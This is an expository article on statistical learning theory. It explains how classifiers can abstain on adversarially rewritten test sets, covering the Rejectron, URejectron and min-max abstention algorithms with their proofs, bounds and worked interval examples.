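# Adversaries that know the learner's code: white-box and black-box manipulation of test sets in learning theory

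## What the learner, the test set and the adversary are

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a program that has seen labelled examples will label new ones. Its usual guarantees assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old. That assumption can fail by accident. For example, a classifier for lung scans whose training data end before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. It can also fail by design, as when spammers distort explicit images until a filter lets them through. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts from these two cases and studies learners whose test examples may be anything at all. The guarantees possible for such a learner depend on what the adversary knows when it picks the test examples. The adversary may know the learner's program, the trained classifier, the original test examples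 it is about to replace, or the random numbers the program has used.

### Learning from honest examples

Examples are points in some set. They could be images or scans, but in the running example below they are real numbers. A fixed distribution P, unknown to the learner, generates them. The learner receives n training examples, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), drawn independently from P. A target rule f labels each one positive or negative. The learner does not know f, but it does know a class C of rules that contains f, an assumption called the realizable case. The learner uses the labeled examples and C to produce a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh draw from P.

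For the running example, let C be the intervals on the line. The rule [a, b] labels every number between a and b positive and every other number negative.

How many examples the learner needs depends on how rich C is, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Intervals shatter the points 1 and 2, because [0, 3] contains both, [0, 1.5] contains only 1, [1.5, 3] contains only 2, and [5, 6] contains neither. They cannot shatter any three points, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d = 2 for intervals. As Hanneke (2015) recalls in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, some finite number of examples suffices for every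 P and every f in C if and only if d is finite.

The simplest learner is an empirical risk minimiser (ERM), which returns a rule in C that makes the fewest errors on the labelled training data. In the realizable case f makes no errors on this data, so the rule the ERM returns makes none either. Usually many rules tie, and an ERM can return any of them. With intervals, for example, one ERM returns the shortest interval that contains all the positive training examples.

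To prove its guarantee, suppose f = [a, b]. The shortest interval lies inside [a, b], so h can err only in two gaps, one at each end. At each end of [a, b], take a stretch that has probability ε/2 under P. If at least one training example lands in each stretch, the gaps together have probability at most ε. All n examples miss a given stretch with probability at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn/2), so the probability that they miss at least one of the two stretches is at most 2e^(−εn/2). For any P, 212 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

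The general result has the same form. To reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, an ERM needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so n examples give an error of about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Hanneke removed this factor with a different learner, a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, which matches a lower bound from 1989. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) surveys these results and reports that the factor is unavoidable in general for learners that must return a rule in C, including ERMs.

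The results that follow use d/n as their benchmark, but it is small only as a probability under P. A region with small probability ε under P may cover a very long stretch of the line, and the proof does not rule out a test set from another source falling entirely inside it.

### Why the learner must be free to abstain

Suppose P puts all its probability on the point 0, and f labels 0 positive. The training data are then n copies of the same labeled example. The targets [−1, 1] and [−1, 5] both fit these data, but they disagree about the point 3. Either answer the learner gives at 3 is wrong under one of the targets, and if it tosses a coin, it is wrong half the time under both. An adversary that sends n copies of 3 therefore causes an error rate of at least one half for one of the targets, and more data from P would not help.

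The learner must therefore be able to abstain. A selective classifier, written h|S, consists of a classifier h and a set S of points on which it answers. It abstains on, or "rejects", any point outside S. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the same object as a classifier paired with a rejection function, and defines its coverage as, in effect, the share of the distribution on which it answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, identifies abstention as the way around the known hardness results for arbitrary changes of distribution.

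A learner that rejects everything makes no errors, so abstentions need a penalty. Goldwasser and colleagues penalize the learner for rejecting honest examples, the ones that P would have produced. Penalizing every rejected test example leads to no useful bound on rejections, because if the adversary has moved the whole test set to the point 3, the learner ought to reject all of it.

### Why the learner must see the test set first

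Abstention is not enough if the learner fixes both h and S before any test example arrives. Suppose h errs at a single point of S. An adversary that finds this point can fill the test set with n copies of it, making the error rate 100%, even if the point has a probability of one in a million under P. The ordinary guarantee limits the total probability of the errors under P, but not how often an adversary can repeat one of them.

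With intervals, the learner can sometimes choose S so cautiously that h|S has no errors. If some training examples are positive, it can reject the stretch between the outermost positive example and the nearest negative one on each side. Its remaining answers are then certain to be correct, whatever the test set contains, and the rejected stretches have little probability under P.

The learner runs into trouble when every training example is negative. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1. The training examples cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and the target might be [5, 6], far from all of them, or a tiny interval inside any one of the gaps. Neither answer is therefore safe at any point strictly inside a gap. The learner can answer without risk only on the training points themselves, and if it answers only there, it rejects practically every fresh draw from P. This can happen in practice, since someone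 who builds a filter for illegal images may have no illegal images to train on.

The learner can avoid this problem by looking at the unlabelled test set. For intervals, Goldwasser and colleagues propose choosing a number k, rejecting every gap that holds more than k test examples, and answering "negative" everywhere else. Since the target contains no training example, it fits inside one gap. If the learner rejects that gap, it makes no errors. Otherwise, the gap holds at most k test examples, so the learner makes at most k errors.

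A test set that the adversary hasn't manipulated rarely triggers the rule. When the n training and n test examples are sorted together, any given run of k + 1 neighbours contains only test examples with probability at most 1/2^(k+1), and there are fewer than 2n such runs. With n = 1,000 and k = 20, the chance that any gap between training examples holds more than 20 test examples is below one in a thousand, and the learner errs on at most 20 of the 1,000 test examples.

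An adversary can fill a gap with test examples to make the learner reject honest examples that lie there. Closing a gap this way takes more than k of the adversary's n test examples, so it can close fewer than n/k gaps, which here means fewer than 50 of the 1,001. A larger k allows more errors but fewer closed gaps. With k near √n, the share of errors and the share of closed gaps both shrink at a rate of about 1/√n. This is much slower than the 1/n rate in the honest case, and the slowdown is not specific to intervals.

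In transductive learning, the learner receives the unlabelled test examples before it must answer. This suits applications that classify in batches. It can also be useful after the fact. For example, a platform that has to classify images immediately can still run a detector over the day's images every night and have people inspect the ones it rejects.

Labelling can be much easier when the learner gets the whole test set at once than when it must label each point before seeing the next. Thresholds, the rules that label everything to the right of some cut-off positive, show this. They are a very simple class, with a VC dimension of 1. Yet Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* that when an adversary presents the points one at a time, there is no finite bound on the learner's mistakes. The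 adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still be. Both labels are possible there, so the learner can be wrong every time.

Most work on adversarial examples restricts the adversary much more. In the standard formulation, which *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives, each honest example has a set of permitted perturbations, such as all images that differ from it by at most a small amount in every pixel. The classifier h must give all of them the original example's label. An adversary without that restriction can submit a point that resembles no honest example, and the correct label is then the one f assigns to that point.

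### The order of play

The game that Goldwasser and colleagues define runs as follows.

1. The learner receives the training examples x with their labels and trains h on them, using an ERM.
2. Nature draws n true test examples, written z, from the same distribution P.
3. The adversary replaces as many of them as it likes with any points it likes. The result is the rewritten test set x̃.
4. The learner receives x̃, without labels and without any sign of which entries the adversary changed, and chooses S.

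Two numbers measure the outcome. The first is the fraction of x̃ on which h|S answers wrongly, and the second is the fraction of the true test examples z that fall outside S. The second number is an upper bound on the fraction of false rejections, meaning abstentions on examples that the adversary left alone. Adding the fraction of examples that the adversary changed gives an upper bound on all rejections. If the adversary rewrites 30 of 100 examples and S leaves out 4 of the true ones, the learner rejects at most 34 of the examples it receives.

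In a second version, the test examples are drawn independently from a distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way, and nobody edits them. The goal is PQ learning, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error under Q and the rejection rate under P add up to at most ε. The rejection rate under Q can exceed the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 (P and Q are identical) to 1 (they do not overlap). When they do not overlap, the bound places no limit on the rejection rate under Q. No useful limit is possible in that case, since the learner may have good reason to reject everything.

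The target f stays the same from training to testing in both versions. The adversary chooses the test points but cannot change their correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of explicit-image detection in the United States, where an image's legal status depends on the image alone. If the law changed between training and testing, f would change too, and the guarantees would no longer hold.

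### What the adversary knows when it moves

An adversary in this game might know any of seven things. "Coins" stands for whatever random choices the learner makes.

| What the adversary knows | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| The learner's code | Run the learner on any data it likes |
| The training data | Retrain h for itself, if training uses no coins |
| The classifier h | Search for errors by looking inside |
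| The target f | Tell for certain which answers of h are errors |
| The true test examples z | Decide which to replace, and place its own among the rest |
| Coins already tossed | Retrain h even if training is random |
| Coins still to be tossed | Work out S in advance for any test set it might submit |

Security practitioners classify attackers more coarsely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts an attack as white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and can perhaps submit queries, and grey-box covers the range between. This classification is too loose for theorems because "full knowledge" leaves open whether the attacker can foresee random choices the system has not yet made. In learning theory, a white-box adversary knows the code, the training data and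 h, but not the outcomes of future random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues also let theirs know f and z. A black-box adversary can only submit inputs to h and see the outputs.

A theorem needs to specify only which quantities the adversary's choice may depend on, not how the adversary reasons. The choice may depend on anything the adversary knows when it moves, so the words "for every choice of the adversary" come after the draw of everything it knows and before the draw of anything it does not know.

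The all-negative interval example shows how much that order matters. P is uniform between 0 and 1, the target is [5, 6], and every training example is negative. An ERM may return any interval that contains no training example, and the one used here returns the middle half of the gap just to the right of x₁, the first example drawn. If x₁ is the rightmost example, it returns the middle half of the stretch from x₁ to 1. We can now compare two statements about points t between 0 and 1.

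- For every t, with probability at least 1 − 1/n over the training examples, h(t) = f(t).
- With probability at least 1 − 1/n over the training examples, for every t, h(t) = f(t).

The first claim is true. The classifier is wrong at t only if x₁ is the nearest training example to the left of t, and each of the n examples is equally likely to hold that position, so the probability of an error at t is at most 1/n. The second claim is false. Whatever the training set, h labels some stretch positive, so it is always wrong at some t and the probability that it is right everywhere is zero.

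Suppose the learner answers everywhere. The first statement then applies to an adversary that has to write down its test set before the training examples exist, so with n = 1,000 the expected error rate is at most 0.1%. An adversary that can look at the training data first can get an error rate of 100% against the same classifier by repeating the middle of the bad gap 1,000 times.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee of the second, stronger form for their algorithm, Rejectron. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draws of x and z, for every x̃, both the error rate on x̃ and the rejection rate on z are small. Because "for every x̃" comes after both draws, x̃ may depend in any way on x and z, and also on h, which x and f determine. The bound therefore holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, and against any adversary that knows less. Their definition of PQ learning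 instead fixes P, Q and f before the draws, so whoever chooses Q may know P, f and the learner's code, but not the training data or the classifier.

Finer distinctions are possible, as in the sequential game that Blanchard and colleagues study, where an adversary inserts its own points into a stream of honest ones. An oblivious adversary must fix all its insertions before the first round. An adaptive adversary can use the whole history, including the learner's earlier answers, but it must still decide whether to corrupt a round before seeing that round's honest example. The adversary that rewrites a test set has an advantage here, because it sees all of z before it changes anything.

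The same scheme covers the learner's coin tosses. If the learner tosses some coins after x̃ arrives, the statement becomes "with high probability over x and z, for every x̃, with high probability over the remaining coins." If the adversary could predict those coins, "for every x̃" would come last.

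## A test set rewritten after the classifier is known

The strongest adversary that Goldwasser and colleagues consider knows x, z, f, h and the learner's code when it submits the rewritten test set x̃. The learner then has only S left to choose. It chooses S using x, the training labels and x̃, and this is enough to keep both errors on x̃ and rejections of true test examples to about √(d/n).

Write err(x̃) for the fraction of the n submitted examples that lie in S and that h labels wrongly, rej(z) for the fraction of the true test examples that lie outside S, and Δ for the fraction of positions that the adversary changed. The introduction used rej(z) to limit the rejections that the learner does see, and the reason is short. If the learner rejects x̃ᵢ and the adversary left that position alone, then x̃ᵢ = zᵢ, so zᵢ is outside S too and the false rejection counts towards rej(z). Every other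 rejection falls on a changed position, so

rej(x̃) ≤ rej(z) + Δ.

An adversary can try to raise either err(x̃) or rej(z). Both attacks can be illustrated by learning intervals from all-negative training data. Let n = 10,000, let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the target be [5, 6]. Suppose C includes the empty interval, which labels everything negative, and the ERM returns it as h. Then h errs on exactly the points of [5, 6]. To cause errors, the adversary submits copies of 5.5, which h mislabels if the learner doesn't reject them. To cause false rejections, it places many test points in gaps between training examples. Because it has seen z, it can choose the gaps that contain the most true test examples and leave those examples unchanged.

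### How Rejectron chooses S

Rejectron, the algorithm that meets this adversary, takes a tolerance ε and works in rounds.

1. Train h on the labelled examples with the ERM, and let S contain every point.
2. Find the rule c in C with the highest score (defined below).
3. If that score is at most ε, stop and return h with the current S.
4. Otherwise remove from S every point where c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

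The score of a rule c is the fraction of x̃ that lies in S and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the fraction of x on which they disagree. The first term is at most 1, and a single disagreement on a training example subtracts (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, so any rule that disagrees with h on the training data has a negative score. Since h itself scores 0, the highest-scoring rule in each round agrees with h on all the training data. The training labels therefore give no reason to prefer h to that rule, and if the two disagree on a large share of the test set, the learner has no grounds for trusting h on those points.

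The learner can find the best rival with one call to the ERM, even if the class C is infinite. It builds an artificial data set that contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each test example still in S, labelled the opposite way from h. On this data set, a rule c makes n + 1 errors for every training example where it disagrees with h, and one error for every remaining test example where it agrees with h. If M test examples remain in S, c makes M − n·s(c) errors in total, where s(c) is its score, so the rule with the fewest errors has the highest score.

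Each round that does not end the algorithm removes more than a fraction ε of the test set from S, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. The learner can store h and the rivals c₁, …, c_T instead of a list of the points in S, because a point is in S if they all give it the same label.

In the interval example, Rejectron becomes the gap rule from the introduction, with k = εn. Since h is negative everywhere, c and h disagree exactly on the points inside c. Because c cannot contain a training example, the best c covers the test examples in the gap that holds the most of them. With ε = 0.0763, the value given by the theorem below for n = 10,000, a round continues only if some gap holds at least 763 test examples.

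Suppose the adversary changes 8,000 of the 10,000 positions, turning 4,000 into copies of 5.5 and spreading the other 4,000 evenly over the five gaps with the most true test examples. In the first round, the best rival covers 5.5, with a score of about 0.4, and Rejectron rejects the copies. The next five rounds close the five crowded gaps, with scores of about 0.08 each. In round seven, no gap holds more than a handful of test examples, so the algorithm stops, having made no errors. By the counting argument from the introduction, with 99% probability no gap holds more than 20 true test examples, so closing six gaps rejects at most 120 of the 10,000. Even if the adversary stops trying to cause errors and uses all its changes to crowd gaps, it can close at most 13, which rejects at most 260 true test examples, or 2.6%.

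The adversary does somewhat better at causing errors. If it submits 762 copies of 5.5 and leaves the rest of the test set unchanged, and no true test example lies beyond the last training example, the best score is 0.0762. Rejectron then stops immediately and misclassifies all 762 copies.

Rejectron may require a lot of computation. It is efficient if the ERM is, but the artificial data set often carries labels that no rule in C fits, and finding the rule with the fewest errors on such data can be very hard. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that all earlier algorithms of this kind rely on ERM oracles. The difficulty arises even for halfspaces, the rules that split space along a flat boundary. They recall that *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) tied the halfspace problem, when nothing is known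 about P, to a form of learning with noisy labels that researchers believe takes time exponential in at least the square root of the dimension. Goel and colleagues get much faster algorithms by assuming that P is a standard distribution such as a Gaussian, but they prove their guarantee for test examples drawn from a distribution, not for a list that an adversary has edited. Against an adversary that edits the list with unlimited computing power, the learner may therefore still need a slow subroutine.

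### Why the error bound holds with certainty

The proof that err(x̃) ≤ ε uses no probability. Since h makes no errors on the training data, it agrees with the target f on every training example, so the penalty in f's score is zero. The score is then the fraction of x̃ that lies in S and on which f and h disagree, which is exactly err(x̃). When Rejectron stops, no rule in C scores above ε. Since f belongs to C, err(x̃) is at most ε.

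The learner doesn't need to know which rule is f, because if the error rate were still above ε, f itself would be a strong enough rival to trigger another round. This holds for every x̃ and every training set, however unrepresentative, since the argument assumes only that f is in C and that the training labels are correct.

The guarantee still holds if an adversary adds its own training examples, provided they have the labels f gives them and the n honest examples stay in. The extra examples can only shrink the set of rivals, and f remains in that set. The learner must raise the weight from n + 1 to more than the new number of training examples, so that one disagreement still outweighs any gain on the test set.

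### Why few honest examples fall outside S

Every rival that Rejectron picks agrees with h on all of x, so no training example falls outside S. Because the true test examples z come from the same distribution as the training examples, one would expect a region that contains none of x to contain little of z. But the adversary has seen z and influences the region through its choice of x̃, so the argument has to cover regions that depend on z.

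Suppose a region R is fixed before any examples are drawn. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, so drawing x and z is equivalent to drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random into two halves. If s of the 2n examples lie in R, the first of them lands in z with probability 1/2, the second then follows it with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is slightly less than 1/2, and so on. The chance that all s land in z and none in x is therefore at most 2^(−s).

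We next count the regions that Rejectron could reject. Each consists of the points on which h, c₁, …, c_T do not all agree, and we count two regions as the same if they contain the same examples out of the 2n. By Sauer's lemma, in the form that Goldwasser and colleagues use, a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2n)^d ways. For example, intervals can label 20,000 points in about 200 million ways, against a limit of 400 million and 2^20,000 conceivable labellings. Since T + 1 rules determine each region, there are at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) regions.

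Adding up the failure probabilities, the chance that any of these regions misses all of x and still contains more than a fraction r of z is at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) · 2^(−rn). This equals δ when

r = (d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

This is their Lemma A.1, which concerns only x and z. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of (x, z), no such region exists. The count already includes every region that any x̃ could lead to, so the adversary cannot choose an x̃ that leads to a bad region, however much it knows about h, f or z.

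Because T is at most 1/ε, T + 1 is at most 2/ε, which gives the trade-off in their Theorem A.2. The error rate is at most ε with certainty and, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every x̃,

rej(z) ≤ ((2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

A smaller ε means fewer errors, but it allows more rounds. More rounds mean more possible regions, and the bound on rejections gets worse. The two bounds are roughly equal when ε is about √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and this is where the slower rate comes from. Theorem 5.3 picks a value that works for both:

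ε* = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over x and z, every x̃ leaves both err(x̃) and rej(z) at or below ε*.

With d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0756 and the second term is 0.0007, so ε* is about 0.076 and Rejectron stops after at most 13 rounds. The learner errs on at most 762 of the 10,000 submitted examples and rejects at most 762 of the true ones. Lowering the failure probability δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises ε* only to 0.078.

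The theorem's bound is slightly loose, because 2/ε overstates T + 1. With 13 rounds, the lemma itself bounds rejections by 4.1%, and with ε = 0.055 both bounds come to 5.5%. Still, learning takes much more data with the adversary than without. For a test set that no adversary has altered and a learner that never abstains, the same counting argument bounds the error rate by 0.35%. A bound of 1% requires about 3,200 training examples in that setting, while Theorem 5.3 requires about 830,000 and a test set of the same size.

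Raising ε allows more errors but lowers the bound on rejections, so ε can be chosen according to which matters more. With the same n and δ, the bound on rejections is 29% when errors are limited to 2%, and 2.9% when they are limited to 20%.

### Why the bound is on z and not on P

Goldwasser and colleagues call their guarantee stronger than a perhaps more natural alternative because theirs holds even when the adversary picks x̃ after seeing z. The alternative would bound the rejection rate on fresh data, meaning the probability that a new draw from P falls outside S. It would require that, with high probability over x, this rate is small for every x̃.

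A useless learner can easily meet the requirement on P. Let P be uniform over a trillion points, and let the learner reject exactly those submitted examples that are not in the training data. It makes no errors on x̃, and it removes at most 10,000 points from S, so a fresh draw from P almost never falls outside S. But if the adversary changes nothing and submits x̃ = z, the learner rejects nearly the whole honest test set, so a bound on rej(z) rules it out.

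If an adversary picks x̃ without using z, then S does not depend on z either, and z is a fresh sample from P for estimating the rejection rate of S. A bound on rej(z) then also bounds the rejection rate under P, up to sampling error.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that the adversary was strong enough. The reviewer argued that an adversary that knows h should also know S and pick its examples from inside S, and that the learner would then have to adapt S again, in the usual arms race. The game already allows part of this. Rejectron uses no random choices, so the adversary can work out which S would follow from any x̃ it might submit, and the guarantee covers whatever it does with that knowledge because it holds for every x̃. But the adversary can't submit one test set, wait for S and then swap in another. A platform that reused yesterday's S for today's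 images would be open to the attack the reviewer describes, so it would have to run Rejectron again on the new batch.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable

No learner can do much better than √(d/n) in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this using a class of rules that each label exactly d whole numbers positive. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, they take P to be uniform over the numbers 1 to 80,000 and choose the two positives at random from the first 400. They also draw the test examples at random from those 400.

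The training data contain only about 47 of the 400 numbers, and nothing distinguishes the other 353 from one another. If the learner rejects them all, it rejects 0.44% of P. If it answers "negative" on all of them, it misclassifies 1/400 of the test examples for each positive it has not seen, so its error rate is usually 0.5%. Answering "positive" would be wrong almost every time. More unlabelled test examples don't help, because the learner could generate them itself. The sum of the rejection and error rates is at least a constant times √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning would achieve about d/n. The example also shows that the gap between the bounds is large, since 0.5% is far below the 7.6% that Theorem 5.3 guarantees.

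The adversary in this first construction does not need to see anything. A second construction, in the paper's Theorem 5.5, requires the adversary to see z and shows how much seeing it helps. Suppose there are m test examples, where m may be much smaller than n. The adversary picks some honest negatives from z that the learner has not seen in training, mixes in unseen positives, and repeats each example the same number of times.

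For m = 200 and d = 2, the adversary takes 20 true test examples that are negative and 1 unseen positive, submits 9 copies of each, and fills the remaining 11 places with copies of a harmless point. The learner sees 21 unfamiliar numbers that occur 9 times each. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least 20 of the 200 true test examples, or 10%. If it labels them all negative, it makes 9 errors, or 4.5%. The adversary hides its own example among true ones, and it needs z to know which true examples would hurt the learner most.

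The general bound on errors plus rejections is of order √(d/min(m, n)). To keep that total below ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test examples. A surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other, so a service that classifies 200 images at a time can't compensate with a million labelled ones, at least for a class this hard. Both lower bounds show that some class of each VC dimension is this hard, but particular classes may be easier.

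### Choosing S without labels

A second algorithm, URejectron, chooses S from the unlabelled training and test examples alone. In each round it looks for a pair of rules in C, rather than a rival to h. The two rules must agree on all the training examples and disagree on as much of the remaining test set as possible. URejectron rejects the points where they disagree and stops when no pair disagrees on more than a fraction ε.

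The proof carries over almost unchanged. The classifier h and the target f are a pair of rules that agree on the training data, so the algorithm cannot stop while h errs on more than ε of the test examples in S. Counting pairs of rules instead of single rules gives the same ε* (Theorem 5.6). The guarantee holds for every f in C at once because the algorithm chooses S without using the labels. One can also train h separately and use the same S for problems with more than two labels, as Goldwasser and colleagues do in their tests on handwritten letters.

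Because URejectron is not given the training labels, it can reject test examples that Rejectron would keep. Suppose the training data for an interval include positives at 0.45 and 0.46, with no training example between them. Every number between the two must be positive, and Rejectron never rejects there, because every interval it compares with its own classifier contains both points. But the empty interval and a short interval inside the gap agree with each other on all the training examples, so if the adversary puts many test examples in the gap, URejectron rejects them, even though their labels are certain. URejectron also needs a more powerful ERM, one that works with the disagreements between two rules in C.

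A simpler approach would be to train one rule to distinguish training examples from test examples and reject any example it classifies as test. With halfspaces, this catches test examples far from all the training data but misses a dense cluster of test examples among the training data, because no single flat boundary can separate the cluster. Two halfspaces that disagree only on a narrow wedge can isolate it.

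Later work has used the same search for disagreement in other settings. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) cites Rejectron as its main motivation. SeqRejectron, from *Learning When to Stop*, extends the method from single examples to sequences of decisions.

### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

The error bound is guaranteed only if f agrees with every training label. If some labels are wrong, h may fit them and disagree with f on those examples. A weight of n + 1 would then rule out f as a rival, and the learner could stop while its error rate on the test set was still high.

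For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some rule in C has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and that the learner knows η. In ordinary learning, a learner could then get an error rate close to η, but here no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates sum to less than √(η/8), even with unlimited data and a class of VC dimension 1.

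With η = 2%, their construction has ten points with a training probability of 1% each and an eleventh with the remaining 90%. Every training label is negative. The target is positive on one of the ten points, chosen at random, so the training label there is always wrong, but the overall error rate is only 1%. The test examples are spread evenly over the ten points and labeled correctly. The learner cannot tell which of the ten is positive. If it rejects all ten, it rejects 10% of the training distribution, and if it answers "negative" on all of them, it gets 10% of the test examples wrong.

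Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this limit if the learner lowers the weight from n + 1 to about 1/√(8η), but the constants are large. For η = 2%, the weight is 2.5, and even with unlimited data the guarantee allows an error rate of 44% and a rejection rate of 80%, which is close to no guarantee. For η = 0.1%, the rates are about 9% and 18%. The method is therefore best suited to problems that a rule in C can solve almost perfectly.

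Random noise is less damaging. In the Massart model, each label is wrong with a probability that can vary between points but stays below some η < 1/2. The correct label is therefore the more likely one at every point, and a learner with enough data can find it, whereas the barrier above relies on a label that is wrong every time. The learner can first train a classifier on a large extra sample, use it to correct the labels of the n training examples, and then run Rejectron as if there were no noise. The extra sample must have on the order of dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²) examples, because all n corrected labels must be right. With d = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is about three trillion examples, ignoring constant factors.

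## A fixed price for each abstention against the same adversary

Goldwasser and colleagues bound errors and false rejections separately, and keeping both small gives a rate of √(d/n). Someone who runs a classifier may care only about the combined loss from errors and abstentions. If a moderator looks at every image that a filter declines to classify, each abstention takes a little of the moderator's time, and each error is as bad as some multiple of that. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a loss of 1 to each error and a fixed loss α below 1 to each abstention, as Chow did in his original model. Against the same adversary, their learner incurs a loss of α for each example the adversary changed, plus a term of order d/n.

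The game is the one from the previous section, except for the learner's last move. Instead of a set S, it chooses for each submitted example x̃ᵢ a probability aᵢ of abstaining. With labels written as 0 and 1, its average cost, or loss, is

loss(f, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [α·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·|f(x̃ᵢ) − h(x̃ᵢ)|].

A learner that knew which examples had changed could abstain on exactly those. Its loss would be αΔ, where Δ is again the fraction of changed positions, plus the loss from its ordinary errors on the rest. The learner here doesn't know which examples changed, but it can match that guarantee.

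### The min-max rule

The learner cannot compute its loss, because the formula contains f. It does know that f belongs to the set V of all rules in C that fit the training labels (the "version space"). For any choice of a, it can therefore work out the worst loss that any rule in V would give it. Min-max abstention (MMA) picks the a that makes this worst case as small as possible:

minimise over a: the maximum of loss(g, a) over all g in V.

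Kalai and Kanade point out that this problem has "no unknowns". The learner knows h, V, x̃ and α, so also knowing P, f or the adversary's changes could not help it find an a with a lower worst case.

For the intervals with all-negative training data, we can solve the problem by hand. Let h be negative everywhere. Every other rule in V fits inside one gap between training examples (counting the stretches at the two ends as gaps), so the worst rule covers the gap where the learner answers most often. If the learner answers at most k test examples per gap, it makes at most k errors. Lowering k by one removes one possible error but adds one abstention in every gap over the new limit. At α = 0.2, this helps as long as fewer than five gaps are over the limit, so MMA abstains in the most crowded gaps until it answers only as many test examples in each as the fifth most crowded gap contains.

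In the previous section, an adversary beat Rejectron by submitting 762 copies of 5.5 among 10,000 examples, just too few to trigger a rejection. The fifth most crowded gap in that test set typically holds about 11 examples. MMA therefore abstains on each copy with a probability of about 98.5% and gets about 11 of them wrong on average. Its loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.076 for Rejectron.

### Why knowing what changed would not help

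Let a* be MMA's choice, and let a′ be the choice that abstains on the changed positions and nowhere else. Since f is in V, the true loss of a* is at most its worst loss over V. Since a* minimises the worst loss, that is at most the worst loss of a′. And the loss of a′ under any rule g is αΔ plus 1/n for each unchanged position where g and h disagree. At an unchanged position x̃ᵢ = zᵢ, so these disagreements all fall on true test examples. Therefore

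loss(f, a*) ≤ αΔ + D/n,

where D is the largest number of true test examples on which any rule in V disagrees with h.

There is no probability in this argument so far. D depends on x, z and h, and the adversary can influence none of them, so it gains nothing from knowing them all. Kalai and Kanade even let it know the learning algorithm's random bits. (The loss averages over the coin tosses that carry out the abstention probabilities.)

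It remains to bound D. The classifier h and any rule in V agree on all n training examples, so D is large only if two rules agree on all of x and disagree on many examples in z. For any one pair that disagrees on k or more of the 2n examples, all the disagreements land in z with probability at most 2^(−k), as in the previous section, and by Sauer's lemma there are fewer than (2n)^(2d)/2 pairs. Adding up over the pairs, D stays below 2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/(2δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm solves the minimisation only to within 1/n, which adds 1 to the numerator and turns log₂(1/(2δ)) into log₂(1/δ). This is Kalai and Kanade's Theorem 3: with probability at least 1 − δ over x and z, for every x̃,

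loss(f, a*) ≤ αΔ + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The proof for Rejectron had to count every region the algorithm might reject, and each region could involve up to 1/ε + 1 rules. The proof for MMA only has to count pairs of rules, because it compares MMA with a single alternative, a′, without considering where MMA abstains. This removes the factor 1/ε that produced the slower rate.

The learner can halve the main part of the second term by choosing h and a together after seeing x̃. The proof can then compare the learner's choice with f instead of h. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term falls from 0.64% to 0.35%, the same as for an unaltered test set. But the learner then has to replace its classifier for each new test set, whereas it can add MMA to a classifier already in use.

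### Computing the abstention probabilities

MMA uses the subroutine FLIP to find the worst rule in V for a given a. FLIP calls the ERM once, using the label-flipping trick from Rejectron with different weights. The artificial data set holds 4n² copies of each training example and 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies, rounded down, of each test example, so test examples on which the learner abstains more often count for less. The ERM again returns a rule that fits all the training labels, and the loss under that rule is within 1/(3n) of the worst in V. An ERM that accepts weighted examples needs only 2n examples.

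The outer minimisation is easier. For a fixed rule g the loss is linear in a, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so standard methods apply. Kalai and Kanade use the ellipsoid method, which keeps a region that contains good solutions and tests its centre, where FLIP returns the worst rule g. To reduce the loss under g, the learner must abstain more where g and h disagree, which lowers the loss by 1 − α per example, or less where they agree, which lowers it by α. The method discards the solutions that don't reduce this loss, about half of the region, and repeats the step on the rest. The number of steps is polynomial in n.

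The weak point is again the ERM, whose task is NP-hard even for disjunctions.

### The two guarantees at the same price

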